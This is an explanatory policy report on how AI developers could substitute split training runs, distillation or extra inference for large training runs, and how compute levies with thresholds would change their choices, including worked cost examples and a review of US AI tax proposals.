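Researchers track training by a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and researchers call the rest reducible loss. The best-known scaling law, named after a 2022 model called Chinchilla, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, E is the unavoidable part, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The other constants come from experiments. Since training takes about 6ND operations, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The usual answer, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, is to increase both at about the same rate. Ten times the compute then pays for a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times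 as much text.

Suppose a developer replaces one run of 10²⁶ operations with ten independent runs of 10²⁵. If reducible loss falls with compute to the power 0.15, as in the scaling law behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule, each of the ten models has 41% more reducible loss than the single large one (10^0.15 = 1.41). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives Chinchilla's exponent for model size as 0.34. Since model size grows with the square root of compute, that implies a power of 0.17 for compute, which would give each smaller model 48% more reducible loss.

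Having ten such models instead of one hardly helps, because each is trained from scratch and learns much the same things from similar text. The practical effect of 41% more reducible loss is harder to judge, because the relationship between loss and test scores is usually S-shaped. The same difference in loss can determine whether a model succeeds at one task but have no effect on another.

The developer could instead combine the ten models in an ensemble, where each model predicts the next word and a program averages the predictions. Kim and colleagues tested this with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. Their best method for training a single model improved as the model grew, but they estimated that its loss would not fall below 3.43 at any size. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than that, and they estimated a limit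 of 3.34 for a very large ensemble.

By the 6ND rule, those three runs took about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, about 30% more than the largest single model Kim and colleagues trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Together, the three small runs achieved something that one large run could not have achieved at any size. Kim and colleagues' favoured explanation is that each model picks up different patterns in the text, so the average draws on more of them.

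This does not contradict the scaling law, which assumes that a larger run has more text to learn from. When the text runs out, a larger run has to reread it. Leading developers may eventually run out of text, since Kim and colleagues estimate that pre-training compute grows fourfold each year and web text only 3%. They predict that their gains would persist with more text. But leading models train on around 15 trillion tokens (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), 75,000 times as many as in the main experiment.

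An ensemble also takes more compute to use than a single model, because every member has to process every question. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and the single model kept 83% of the improvement. That takes a further training run, and most of the single model's advantage comes from the eight earlier runs.

### Runs that build on each other

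A developer can also stop a training run, save the weights and resume from them later. If the next run uses the same kind of text and settings, the result is essentially the model that one longer run would have produced. The main risk is choosing the wrong model size. A model sized for 10²⁵ operations is about 3.2 times too small for 10²⁶, so the developer has to train it on about 3.2 times as much text as would be ideal.

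The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much this raises the loss. If size and text contribute equally to the reducible loss, the small size multiplies half of it by 1.41 and the extra text multiplies the other half by 0.71. The reducible loss is then 6% higher than in the ideal run. A well-planned run would reach the same loss with about two-thirds of the compute. A developer that planned all ten runs in advance could choose the right size at the start and avoid this increase.

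| How the developer spends 10²⁶ operations | Reducible loss (one ideal run = 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten independent runs | 141 for each model |
| Ten consecutive runs, model sized for the first run | 106 |
| Ten consecutive runs, model sized for all ten | 100 |

The last row describes one large run with nine pauses. The model is the same, and whether the developer owes tax depends on whether the law adds the runs together, as the EU guidelines do.

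Carrying on is less effective if the developer changes something between runs. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained small models on web text for different lengths of time. They then either continued with computer code or mathematics, or enlarged the model by copying its layers or widening them, and trained it further. Over more than 450 runs, this formula fitted the final loss better than the alternatives they tried:

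L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. More first-stage training gives the second stage a better starting point, but it also lowers the power on D₂, so each further token helps less, and at some point it is better to start again from scratch. As an invented example, suppose that ten times more second-stage text cuts the reducible loss of a lightly trained model by 21%, a power of 0.10. If heavier first-stage training lowered the power to 0.05, the same increase in text would cut the reducible loss by only 11%.

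Liew and Kato's results suggest that enlarging a heavily trained model saves less compute than enlarging a lightly trained one, and developers now train even small models heavily. The models in Liew and Kato's examples had at most about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. It generally works only if the models started from the same base, since two models trained separately from scratch store what they learn in different places. A developer could train one base model, give ten copies different specialist training and merge the results. That might combine the specialisms, but the base model still has to be good, so merging adds to a large training run more than it replaces one.

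Ten independent training runs achieve roughly as much as a single run with one-tenth of their combined compute. Ten consecutive runs achieve roughly as much as a single run with between two-thirds and all of it. Independent runs would compare better if text became scarce, and consecutive runs would compare worse if the developer had to change the text or enlarge the model along the way.

### Learning from a stronger model

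In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next word, such as "mat" after "the cat sat on the". In distillation, a larger model, or teacher, can give a smaller model, or student, a probability for every possible next word instead of just written answers, so the student gets more information from each example. A developer can also distill another company's model if that company publishes the model's probabilities or permits the use of its answers.

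DeepSeek used written answers to distil R1, its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of improving Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. In one, DeepSeek trained the model directly with reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. In the other, it fine-tuned the model on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right in a single attempt.

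| Test | 32B model, direct reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed 43% to 78% of the gap between R1 and the small model trained with reinforcement learning, depending on the test. DeepSeek concluded that a small model relying on reinforcement learning would need enormous computing power and might still not match a distilled one. The comparison leaves out the computing power used to train R1, which produced the samples for distillation.

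A student can learn to work through maths problems without acquiring the rest of what a large model knows. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But it scored 33.8% on the science questions, against 49.9% for GPT-4o, and about half as much as GPT-4o on programming.

A student model that takes little compute to run may still have taken a lot to train. Qwen's developers say they trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly the same as the usual estimate for R1. In this case, distillation replaced the reinforcement learning that comes after pre-training, but still required a large pre-training run.

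*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities, as a replacement for pre-training. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. If the teacher already existed, or the developer also wanted it for other purposes, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, up to a compute limit that rose with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary training was at least as good. If the developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training was always better.

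The teacher's share can be large. In an invented example, a teacher with 70 billion parameters trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a student with 7 billion parameters then learns from the teacher's predictions on 140 billion tokens.

| Stage | Operations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²³ | 96% |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2.0 × 10²² | 3% |
| Training the student | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 1% |

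A rule that counted only the student's own training would miss 99% of the compute. If the developer made ten students from the same teacher, each would account for about 8.4 × 10²² operations, a seventh of what training one student alone would take. Distillation saves the most compute when several students share a teacher.

Distillation is therefore better at copying an ability to other models than at creating one. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate that it can save up to 90% of the compute is a reasonable upper bound when a good teacher is available and the compute used to train it isn't counted. If that compute is counted and there is only one student, distillation uses more compute than training the student directly. Busbridge and colleagues found that students eventually got worse as the teacher improved, because its predictions became too hard for them to imitate.

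### Students that overtake their teachers

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. If it never could, a developer would still need at least one very large run to reach a new level of ability. Busbridge and colleagues found that some students reached a lower loss than their teachers, typically when the student was the stronger learner. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the output of another model of the same design, and the student's loss was lower than the teacher's.

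The most dramatic exception is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which Ord (2025) describes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The program started with an untrained network. To choose each move, a search procedure ran the network thousands of times on possible continuations, which produced better play than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves from the search. The improved network made the next search better, and DeepMind trained the network again on the new moves. Ord calls the search step amplification and the training step distillation.

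DeepMind repeated the cycle about every 25,000 games. After 36 hours, the program was better than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network, which had learned from slower versions of itself, had a rating of 3,055 even without search, the level of a professional.

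Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so the result of each game showed whether the program's moves had worked. The method may not carry over to language models. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search while developing R1 and reported that it did not work well. A text has far more possible continuations than a Go position, and the company could not train a model to judge half-finished answers reliably.

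DeepSeek did succeed with a simpler method. It gave R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, problems with known answers, had it attempt each one 16 times and reinforced the attempts that turned out better. R1-Zero had no stronger model to learn from, only an automatic check of its answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

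A small developer might not be able to repeat this. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. It succeeded only after moving to models with 32 billion or more. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter maths model reached 22.3%, a clear improvement but far below R1-Zero's score.

These methods still use computation. R1-Zero generated 16 long answers for every problem. As with AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the developer avoids a levy on that computation only if the law doesn't count it.

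### More computation per answer

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts do not change a model's weights. Repeated attempts also require a way to choose among the answers, such as running the code, having another model grade them, or taking the most common one.

With a perfect checker, repeated attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of solving a problem. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over 20 attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving the problem, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 18% chance. A model that cannot solve the problem gains nothing from more attempts.

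Without a checker the gains are much smaller. When GPT-4o made 64 attempts at each AIME question and a vote picked the answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A vote picks the right answer only when it is already the most common one. R1 gained more from voting, rising from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of its 64 attempts was right on 90% of the questions, so even a perfect checker would have added only about 3 more points.

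Longer reasoning did much better than voting, but only after a model had trained for it. On 366 problems from maths competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens. DeepSeek found that voting over 16 attempts barely improved GPT-4o's score, even though it then used more tokens than R1. Part of what looks like a gain from computation at the time of use therefore comes from the earlier reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues also say that R1 still generates more reasoning than some simple questions need.

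Distillation and repeated attempts also work together. The student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 in single attempts and 83.3% when it used the most common answer from 64 attempts, slightly better than its teacher, R1, in a single attempt. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 64 answers from the student take about 12 times as much computation as one answer of the same length from R1. The test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so this result does not establish that the student is better, but it does show that a small model can make up a large deficit on problems of this kind.

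### How much training it replaces

Snell and colleagues compared the two uses of compute in a 2025 ICLR paper. On maths problems that a small model could sometimes solve, giving it more compute per question worked better than using a model 14 times larger, for the same total compute. The larger model was better on the hardest problems. The small model's advantage also shrank when it had to answer many questions, because it needs the extra compute for each one.

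*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a simplified learning problem, reaches a similar conclusion. Generating more candidate answers works better than more training if the model that grades them is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Roberts and colleagues asked how developers should train a model when they know it will make many attempts. They fitted their scaling law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. To compare the models fairly, they gave each the same compute per answer, so smaller models could make more attempts. One pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as 70 passes through a one-billion-parameter model.

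On all eight tasks, the best plan was to train a much smaller model on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The researchers then trained such models, which did better than conventional ones, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. A developer limited to just under 10²⁵ operations can therefore get more out of them by planning for heavy use after training, though this doesn't reduce the compute used in training. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker, and they had to extrapolate a very long way from their small models to runs of 10²⁵ operations.

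Ord cites a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that using ten times more compute per answer generally improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. At that rate, a developer that cut its training compute to a tenth would need 10 to about 125 times more compute per answer to make up for it. A cut to a hundredth would require 100 to about 16,000 times more, and the gains may well have run out by then. These estimates predate the first reasoning models, which can use much more compute before their gains level off. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more than the company's smallest reasoning model.

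The substitution saves compute overall only if the model gives few enough answers. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 5,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Cutting its training from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ saves 9 × 10²⁵. That saving is gone after 10 billion answers if each then takes ten times as much computation, or after about 700 million if each takes 125 times as much. (This ignores that a model with less training would probably be smaller, and so need less computation per token.) A popular chatbot might reach either number within weeks, whereas a specialist research tool might never do so.

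The kind of task matters at least as much as these averages. According to Ord, extra computation helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer objectively, as in maths and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time or a lot of methodical thought. It helps less with facts the model never learned. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 has much more training in reasoning and thinks for longer. R1 scored 41 points higher than V3 on the AIME maths test but only 5 points higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 4 points lower on the Chinese version of SimpleQA.

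### Whether training thresholds are out of date

Some researchers conclude from these results that training compute is no longer a sensible basis for regulation. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Caparelli Piochi argues that rules based only on training have fallen behind the way people deploy models. His main example is R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training on about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. He would require developers to declare the maximum amount of reasoning users can select, test for dangerous capabilities at that setting, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

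R1 is a good example of a capable model below the threshold, but it is weaker evidence that computation at the time of use made the difference. DeepSeek also used a different architecture, different data and a lot of reinforcement learning, and it released R1 several months after OpenAI had shown what was possible. The poster repeats the claim that small models can outperform models 14 times larger, but omits the condition that the small model must already have some success with the problem. It also says that one task by an AI agent can take hundreds of calls to a model and that the total can exceed the compute used in training, which is true over a model's lifetime but not for a single task. With the model in the last example, 500 calls of 20,000 tokens each take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so matching R1's training would take well over a million such tasks.

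His proposal to test models at their highest setting does not depend on any of these claims, because a test at a low setting can miss what the same weights can do at a high one, whatever the reason for the difference. He acknowledges that his reforms do not cover distillation, and that declaring a maximum works only when the developer controls the computers that run the model.

Caputo argued in January 2025 that laws based on pre-training were becoming less suited to the technology, partly because leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. But the following month xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with well over 10²⁶ FLOP, so the largest runs were still growing. Grok 3's size does not show whether the additional compute was worth its cost, which was the more important part of his argument.

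Ord's position is more moderate. He calculates that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more computation per answer. But like the researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, he would keep the thresholds, because a model with more training can also use extra computation per answer. He considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to reason at length. Since most leading developers now train their models this way, the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of their models.

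Ord also points out that a user can concentrate computation on a few tasks, whereas a larger training run increases the computation needed for every answer. Using 100,000 times the normal amount for every answer from a popular model would be impossible, but using it for one answer, in the example above, would take 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁵. Someone who wanted to misuse a model might need only a handful of answers and could use that much computation on each, which would help if the model's performance did not level off first.

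## Calculating how developers would respond to different compute levies

Most proposals to tax AI are meant to raise money, and few would tax training directly. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, separate taxes on the stock of computing equipment from taxes on its use. A tax on the stock falls on whoever owns the chips, so it discourages companies from building data centres. A tax on use falls on what the chips produce, such as the tokens a chatbot writes, and they would charge it only when the buyer is a final consumer. A levy on training runs fits neither type well, because it taxes a use of the chips that is several steps away from any consumer. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI development from compute taxes.

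The two taxes on use discussed most often are token taxes and FLOP taxes. Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?* describes a token tax as a charge on the tokens a provider bills for, and a FLOP tax as a charge on the operations used to train or run a model. *Position* (2026), which favours token taxes, concedes that FLOP taxes may be easier to audit. It objects that a more efficient model can write the same 1,000 tokens and displace the same amount of human work with half the operations, which halves the tax. It suggests combining the two taxes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions taxing the number of FLOP each company uses as one way to discourage waste.

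Members of the US Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026. The table draws on Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* and Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The rates for Casar's bill come from a summary by PolicyRisk.

| Sponsor | What the tax would fall on | Rate and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders (S. 4825) | Company stock, once | 50%, for companies with over $200 million in AI receipts |
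| Casar (H.R. 10044) | Tokens or AI sales | 2% or 3% while unemployment is at most 5%, higher after that |
| Salinas (H.R. 10102) | Electricity used by data centres | 1 cent per kWh, for sites over 1 megawatt |
| Wyden (draft) | Data centres' gross receipts | Undecided, but higher for the largest cloud companies |
| Gallego (white paper) | Data centres' gross receipts | 10% |

The Sanders bill contains a large notch. On its face, a company worth $4 billion would keep all its stock if its AI receipts were $199 million, but would hand over half of it, worth $2 billion, if they were $201 million. Casar's bill taxes the value of a company's tokens or its AI revenue, whichever is higher. In an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said this stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

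Some supporters want to slow AI down. An op-ed in The American Prospect, which Casar's office republished, says an AI tax should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs, and the economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. None of the five proposals taxes training operations above a threshold. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile opinion piece, says the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations but would halt work on systems above it instead of taxing that work. Informal proposals come closer to a threshold levy. One would multiply a model's size by the amount of its training data and tax the result above an allowance.

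No tax on training operations appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026. The closest equivalent is Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity, set at 1.1 cents per kWh from July 2026 to June 2028, with annual collections capped at $600 million (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Training a model there with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would use nearly 300 million kWh, assuming H100 chips that run at 40% of their maximum speed and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. The tax would come to about $3.2 million, which is very little for a run that might cost hundreds of millions, and the tax has no threshold to stay below.

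Federal taxes may follow. Wyden is due to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027. According to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Congress is more likely to withdraw data centres' existing tax breaks than to pass Wyden's new tax in full.

### Objections and replies

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, objects that computation is an input to other goods, from new drugs to weather forecasts. A standard result in tax theory, due to Diamond and Mirrlees, is that a government in need of revenue should tax final goods and leave inputs alone, because a tax on an input makes everyone who uses it produce less efficiently. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's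 economic advisory council, which the article discloses.)

This is a strong objection to a compute tax as a way to raise money, but the result assumes that the input does no harm to outsiders. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they leave out taxes meant to change behaviour, including those aimed at existential risk. Albrecht accepts that a compute tax would slow automation, but suggests that computation may benefit outsiders, for instance by making chips cheaper for everyone later, which would justify a subsidy. He distrusts such arguments in either direction. The disagreement is therefore over whether very large training runs do more harm than good to people outside the company, which tax theory cannot settle.

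Even someone sure of the harm would struggle to set the rate. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the harms AI companies impose on others, but call its probability inherently speculative. The harm per operation also varies. The first training run of a new size plausibly adds more risk than the tenth, so a flat rate would charge the first developer too little and later ones too much.

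The think tank ITIF makes four objections in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. Two of them, that the tax would not protect government revenue and that AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment, do not apply to a levy intended to reduce risk. The third, slower productivity growth, is a real drawback of any such levy. The fourth is that developers would move abroad. Suppose training a $600 million model in another country costs 10% more. With a 20% levy at home, a developer would save $60 million by training the model there.

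A government could charge the levy when a company offers a model to customers, wherever the model was trained, as Britain charges importers of soft drinks. The government would then depend on records kept in other countries, and a developer that used its model only internally might owe nothing.

Albrecht also argues that legislators cannot define taxable compute. Companies would relabel their computation to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover everything with a processor. A high threshold solves the second problem, because ordinary uses such as video games fall far below 10²⁶ operations. But it worsens the first, since a developer could avoid the tax on a whole run by relabelling a small part of it. The op-ed in The American Prospect points out that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, but a developer does not bill anyone for training in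 its own data centre.

### A larger run or more inference

In this invented example, a developer can offer the same service in two ways, and we assume it cannot split a training run into untaxed pieces. Option A is to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations for $600 million and spend I on inference over the model's life. Option B is to train a weaker model for $200 million, staying just under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and make up for the weakness with three times as much inference, costing 3I.

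Without a levy, A costs 600 + I and B costs 200 + 3I, in millions of dollars, so A is cheaper if I is more than $200 million. If the government charges 20% of the full cost of any run that reaches the threshold, A costs $120 million more and the break-even point rises to $260 million. With a 100% levy, it rises to $500 million.

Only developers between the old and new break-even points switch. With the 20% levy, these developers expect to spend between $200 million and $260 million on inference. Developers below $200 million would have chosen B anyway, and those above $260 million choose A and pay the levy. A developer with a very busy service that spends $2 billion on inference under A would spend another $4 billion under B, so it would switch only if the levy exceeded $3.6 billion, six times the cost of the run.

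If I is $230 million, A costs $830 million before tax and B costs $890 million. A developer that switches from A to B therefore wastes $60 million of real resources, since the service is by assumption only as capable as before, and the government collects nothing.

The factor of three is the most doubtful number here. If B needs m times as much inference as A, and the levy on A is T, A is cheaper when

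I > (600 + T − 200)/(m − 1).

The exchange rates that Ord cites imply that m is between about 3 and 10 for a run one-third the size. The value could be nearer 2 if the smaller model also needs less computation per token.

| Inference that B needs | Break-even without a levy | With a 20% levy | With a 100% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | $400 million | $520 million | $1,000 million |
| 3 times | $200 million | $260 million | $500 million |
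| 5 times | $100 million | $130 million | $250 million |
| 10 times | $44 million | $58 million | $111 million |

In every row, the 20% levy raises the break-even point by 30% and the 100% levy raises it by 150%. The exchange rate determines which developers switch, but not obviously how many. The developers that switch are companies with fairly large services at a factor of two, and companies that expect few customers at a factor of ten.

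Considering only two options exaggerates how much developers would switch, because a developer can also train a model of intermediate size. Suppose training cost is proportional to operations, and halving the operations doubles the inference needed. The developer with I of $230 million could then train with 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, for $340 million plus a levy of $68 million, and spend about $406 million on inference. The total of $814 million is less than either A or B would cost under the levy, so the developer would choose the intermediate run and pay the levy on it.

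If developers can choose any run size, only those that would otherwise have used between 1 × 10²⁶ and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations cut their runs to the threshold under the 20% levy. A 100% levy raises the upper limit of this range to 2.4 × 10²⁶. With the least favourable of Ord's exchange rates, the upper limits are about 1.4 × 10²⁶ for the 20% levy and 1.9 × 10²⁶ for the 100% levy. A developer that would have chosen 3 × 10²⁶ still pays the 100% levy, but cuts its run to about 2.1 × 10²⁶. Most of the effect on the very largest runs therefore comes from the rate rather than the threshold.

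### When inference cannot catch up

The larger run might produce a capability that the smaller model cannot match with any amount of inference. The developer then has to compare revenue as well as costs. Suppose both models cost the same to run. A costs $400 million more than B, so the developer chooses A if the new capability would bring in more than $400 million in extra revenue. The 20% levy raises that figure to $520 million, and the 100% levy raises it to $1 billion.

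A company that expects an extra $2 billion pays either levy, much as Coca-Cola kept its sugar and paid the tax. If the new capability also makes the model dangerous, the government collects revenue from the run it was worried about but doesn't stop it. A levy can still stop a run whose commercial value is modest or very uncertain. If a developer cares only about the average outcome, it values a 40% chance of earning the $2 billion, with no extra revenue otherwise, at $800 million, so it would pay the 20% levy but not the 100% one.

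### Five tax bases

How much developers gain from each way of avoiding a levy depends on the tax base, the quantity the levy applies to. To compare tax bases, we assume the same rate for each, $40 million per 10²⁶ operations, which is 20% of the assumed cost of computing. The break-even column is for the original choice between A and B, with B needing three times the inference.

| Tax base | Break-even | Rewards split runs? | Rewards distillation? | Rewards extra inference? | Administration |
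|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, if above 10²⁶ | $260 million | Yes, most of all | Yes, if the student's run is small | Yes, most of all | Few taxpayers, but expensive disputes at the threshold |
| Only operations above 10²⁶ in each run | $240 million | Yes | Yes, if the student's run is small | Yes | Few taxpayers and smaller disputes |
| Every training operation | $240 million | No | Only if the teacher escapes the tax | Yes | Very many taxpayers |
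| Developer's yearly total above 10²⁶ | $240 million | Only across companies or years | Only if the teacher is another company's or from another year | Yes | Few taxpayers, but officials must trace related companies |
| All compute, including inference | $200 million | No | Only if the teacher escapes the tax | No | Many data centres to meter |

The most serious weakness of the first two bases is that developers could split training runs. If the law treated three consecutive stages of just under 10²⁶ operations as separate runs, a developer could get essentially the same model and save $120 million under the first base or $80 million under the second, so it would have no reason to turn to extra inference. Both bases therefore need a rule that adds linked runs together, like the one in the EU guidelines.

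Counting errors matter much less if the levy applies only to compute above the threshold. If one of the EU's two counting methods gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ for a run and the other gives 0.8 × 10²⁶, the choice of method changes the tax by $44 million when the levy covers the whole run and by $4 million when it covers only the excess.

A tax on every training operation removes the need to decide where one run ends and another begins, but it applies to every university and start-up that trains a model. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing any form of training could discourage companies from adapting existing models to their own needs, which is often beneficial. A levy on yearly total compute avoids most of these problems because small developers stay within the allowance. A company could split itself up to get several allowances, as British officials feared drinks companies would, or spread a run over New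 Year to use two years' allowances. Treating related companies as one and counting compute over any 12-month period would prevent the simplest versions of these tactics.

The last base makes both options 20% more expensive, so it doesn't change the choice between A and B. It also taxes every hospital and bank that uses AI, which is Albrecht's main worry. A token tax alone has the opposite bias to a training levy. If it added 20% to the cost of inference, the break-even point would fall from $200 million to about $167 million, and more developers would choose the larger run. The combination suggested in *Position* could cancel the two biases if the rates matched.

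Officials could measure all compute in chip-hours at data centres. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on purchases of computing power would encourage large companies to build their own data centres, so they suggest a charge per unit that includes internal use. Separating AI from other computing would still be difficult. Electricity is easier to meter. In Virginia, utilities add the state's electricity consumption tax to each data centre's monthly bill, and operators report the power they generate themselves, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. But under an electricity tax, a developer with more efficient chips would pay less for the same training run.

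### Counting the teacher's compute

A government could discourage distillation by counting the teacher's compute towards each student's total. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and distils it into ten students, each trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Under a levy on whole runs, the company owes $120 million for the teacher and nothing for the students. If the government adds the teacher's compute to each student's, each student counts as 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the company owes $128 million for it. The company then pays a total of $1.4 billion, although it used only 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

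The government could avoid this by using the teacher's compute only to decide whether the student is above the threshold, then taxing just the student's own operations. Each student would owe $8 million and the company would owe $200 million, the same as under a tax on every training operation. The company would still have a milder incentive to distil, because a student uses less taxable compute than a second large model.

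The rule is harder to apply when the teacher model belongs to someone else. A start-up that trains on answers from a closed model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train that model. It may not even know that it is training on a model's output, since text from the web now includes a lot of AI writing. Officials would need to exempt developers whose deliberate distillation fell below some minimum, and developers could then stay under that threshold to avoid the rule.

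### Which assumptions the drinks and car evidence supports

The records on drinks and cars support the assumption behind these calculations that companies compare a levy with the cost of avoiding it. They also suggest that companies try the cheapest response first, as Japanese carmakers and American cigar makers did when they made their products heavier. If the law allowed it, developers would presumably split a training run long before they tripled their spending on inference.

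The prediction that the busiest services would keep the larger training run has much less support, and the evidence from cars suggests the opposite. The cost of redesigning a car is largely fixed, so the best-selling models were the most likely to be redesigned to cross a threshold. But making up for a smaller training run with extra inference adds a cost to every answer, so it would be most expensive for popular services. Full-sugar Coca-Cola is a closer parallel, because the main risk of changing its recipe was losing customers who disliked the new taste, and that risk also grew with sales.

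The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute has to come from experiments on models, because data on drinks and car taxes can't provide it. The calculations also assume that a developer knows its inference spending in advance, but it has to choose the size of a training run before it knows how many people will use the model. A drinks company has years of sales figures for an established brand.

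The drinks and car records also give no basis for estimating how many developers would move training abroad to avoid a levy. Britain taxes drinks sold in the country wherever they are made, and Spain taxes cars when buyers register them, so neither tax gives companies a reason to move production. A levy charged where training takes place would give developers a reason to move it.
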